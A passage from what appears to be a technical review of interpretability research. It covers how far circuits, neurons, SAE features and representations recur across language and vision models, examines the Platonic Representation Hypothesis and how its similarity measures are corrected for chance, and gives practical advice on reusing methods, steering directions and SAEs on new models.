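More recent comparisons support the same conclusion. Wilam's two programming models favoured similar constructs but processed them in very different layers. McCann used one bracket model to predict how much removing each of ten components would harm a model trained from another seed. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models gave nearly the same outputs.

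This is closer to the weak form of universality than the strong one, as were the results from small networks that learned arithmetic. Early vision had suggested a stronger form, because Schubert and colleagues found the same two weight components behind high-low frequency detectors in several image networks. The language studies compare what the parts of a circuit do, but much less often check whether their weights match.

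### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and improve, their representations become more alike across architectures, tasks and kinds of data. The hypothesis concerns how a model arranges its inputs overall, rather than the particular computations studied in work on circuits. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. If that is right, a model trained only on text and a model trained only on images should come to represent dogs in similar ways.

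Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, one finds the $k$ inputs that a model represents most similarly and counts how many of them the other model also selects:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of neighbours of input $i$ in the two models. With 1,000 inputs and 10 neighbours each, the sets from unrelated models would overlap by about 1%. An overlap of 20% would be far above chance, but eight of every ten neighbours would still differ between the models.

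Two models can also match on which inputs are nearest neighbours but differ on the distances between them. If one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 3, each input has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the third input is nine units from the second in one model and two units in the other.

This difference matters for the correction for chance in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the correction compares each score with scores for randomly shuffled inputs. After the correction, a clear trend remained only in models' agreement on which inputs are neighbours. The trend largely disappeared for CKA and two other measures of overall geometry, and models did not increasingly agree on how far apart neighbours were.

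The scores need correcting partly because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so larger models have more chances to score well by luck. Shi and colleagues think correcting for this choice of layers may have removed a real trend in overall geometry, so the wider form of the hypothesis is still open.

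Untrained models provide another reason for caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in input processing and was strongest on hard problems that the models failed to solve. The paper argues that similar architectures and text lead models to represent what they read in a shared way, but that models don't share the computations they use to reason about it.

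A high CKA need not come from learning, as untrained image networks also show. The paper's suggestion that training makes models less alike in every sense is less clear. Two trained models could learn many of the same features and still have a lower CKA because they give those features different strengths.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers have not agreed on what models are converging on. It also notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. That would explain why models trained on similar text agree, even if they have not found the one correct description of reality.

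Edges and curves have no obvious counterpart in text, so their recurrence in vision models gave no good reason to expect image and language models to agree. If models trained on different kinds of data increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, that would be new evidence for a broad kind of universality. But this evidence concerns relations between inputs, and two models could both place a spaniel near a terrier without sharing any neuron, SAE feature or circuit.

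### Reusing work on a new model

Methods are the easiest thing to reuse. The correlation test for neurons needs only the two models and some text. To look for induction heads, a researcher can give a model the same random string of tokens twice and check which heads, during the second copy, attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict them from its knowledge of language. Neither test requires the new model to contain what the old one did.

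Many findings from one model are best treated as hypotheses about others. Researchers can check a new model for the functions that universal neurons perform in GPT-2, such as switching off attention heads or making the model less likely to predict years. They can also use a known circuit to decide which steps to test and in what order. This could save months of work even if every component is in a different place. If the search fails, they still have to consider whether the feature is absent or spread over several neurons.

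A direction found in one model can be used in another, but it usually needs some adjustment. McCann took directions that steer one Pythia seed and added them unchanged to another, where they changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. Researchers can translate a direction by fitting a map between the two models on shared text. They should then check that the translated direction has the intended effect, because matching the activations does not guarantee it.

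An SAE's feature labels might no longer explain what a model does after the model is modified, even if the SAE still describes its activations well. Borobia and colleagues applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 after removing half of the model's weights with Wanda, a pruning method that takes account of activations. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the original model, and they conclude that researchers can keep using such SAEs without retraining. But the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 64 to about 34,000, which means it had almost stopped working as a language model.

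Researchers can assume very little about a new model without checking. An ordinary transformer trained on text very likely has some form of induction head, but its location can't be assumed. To compare SAE features between two models, a researcher should first train at least two SAEs with different seeds on each model. If a feature recurs across seeds in each model and the two models' versions match, there is good reason to reuse its label provisionally. Removing the feature from both models would test whether it does the same job in each.
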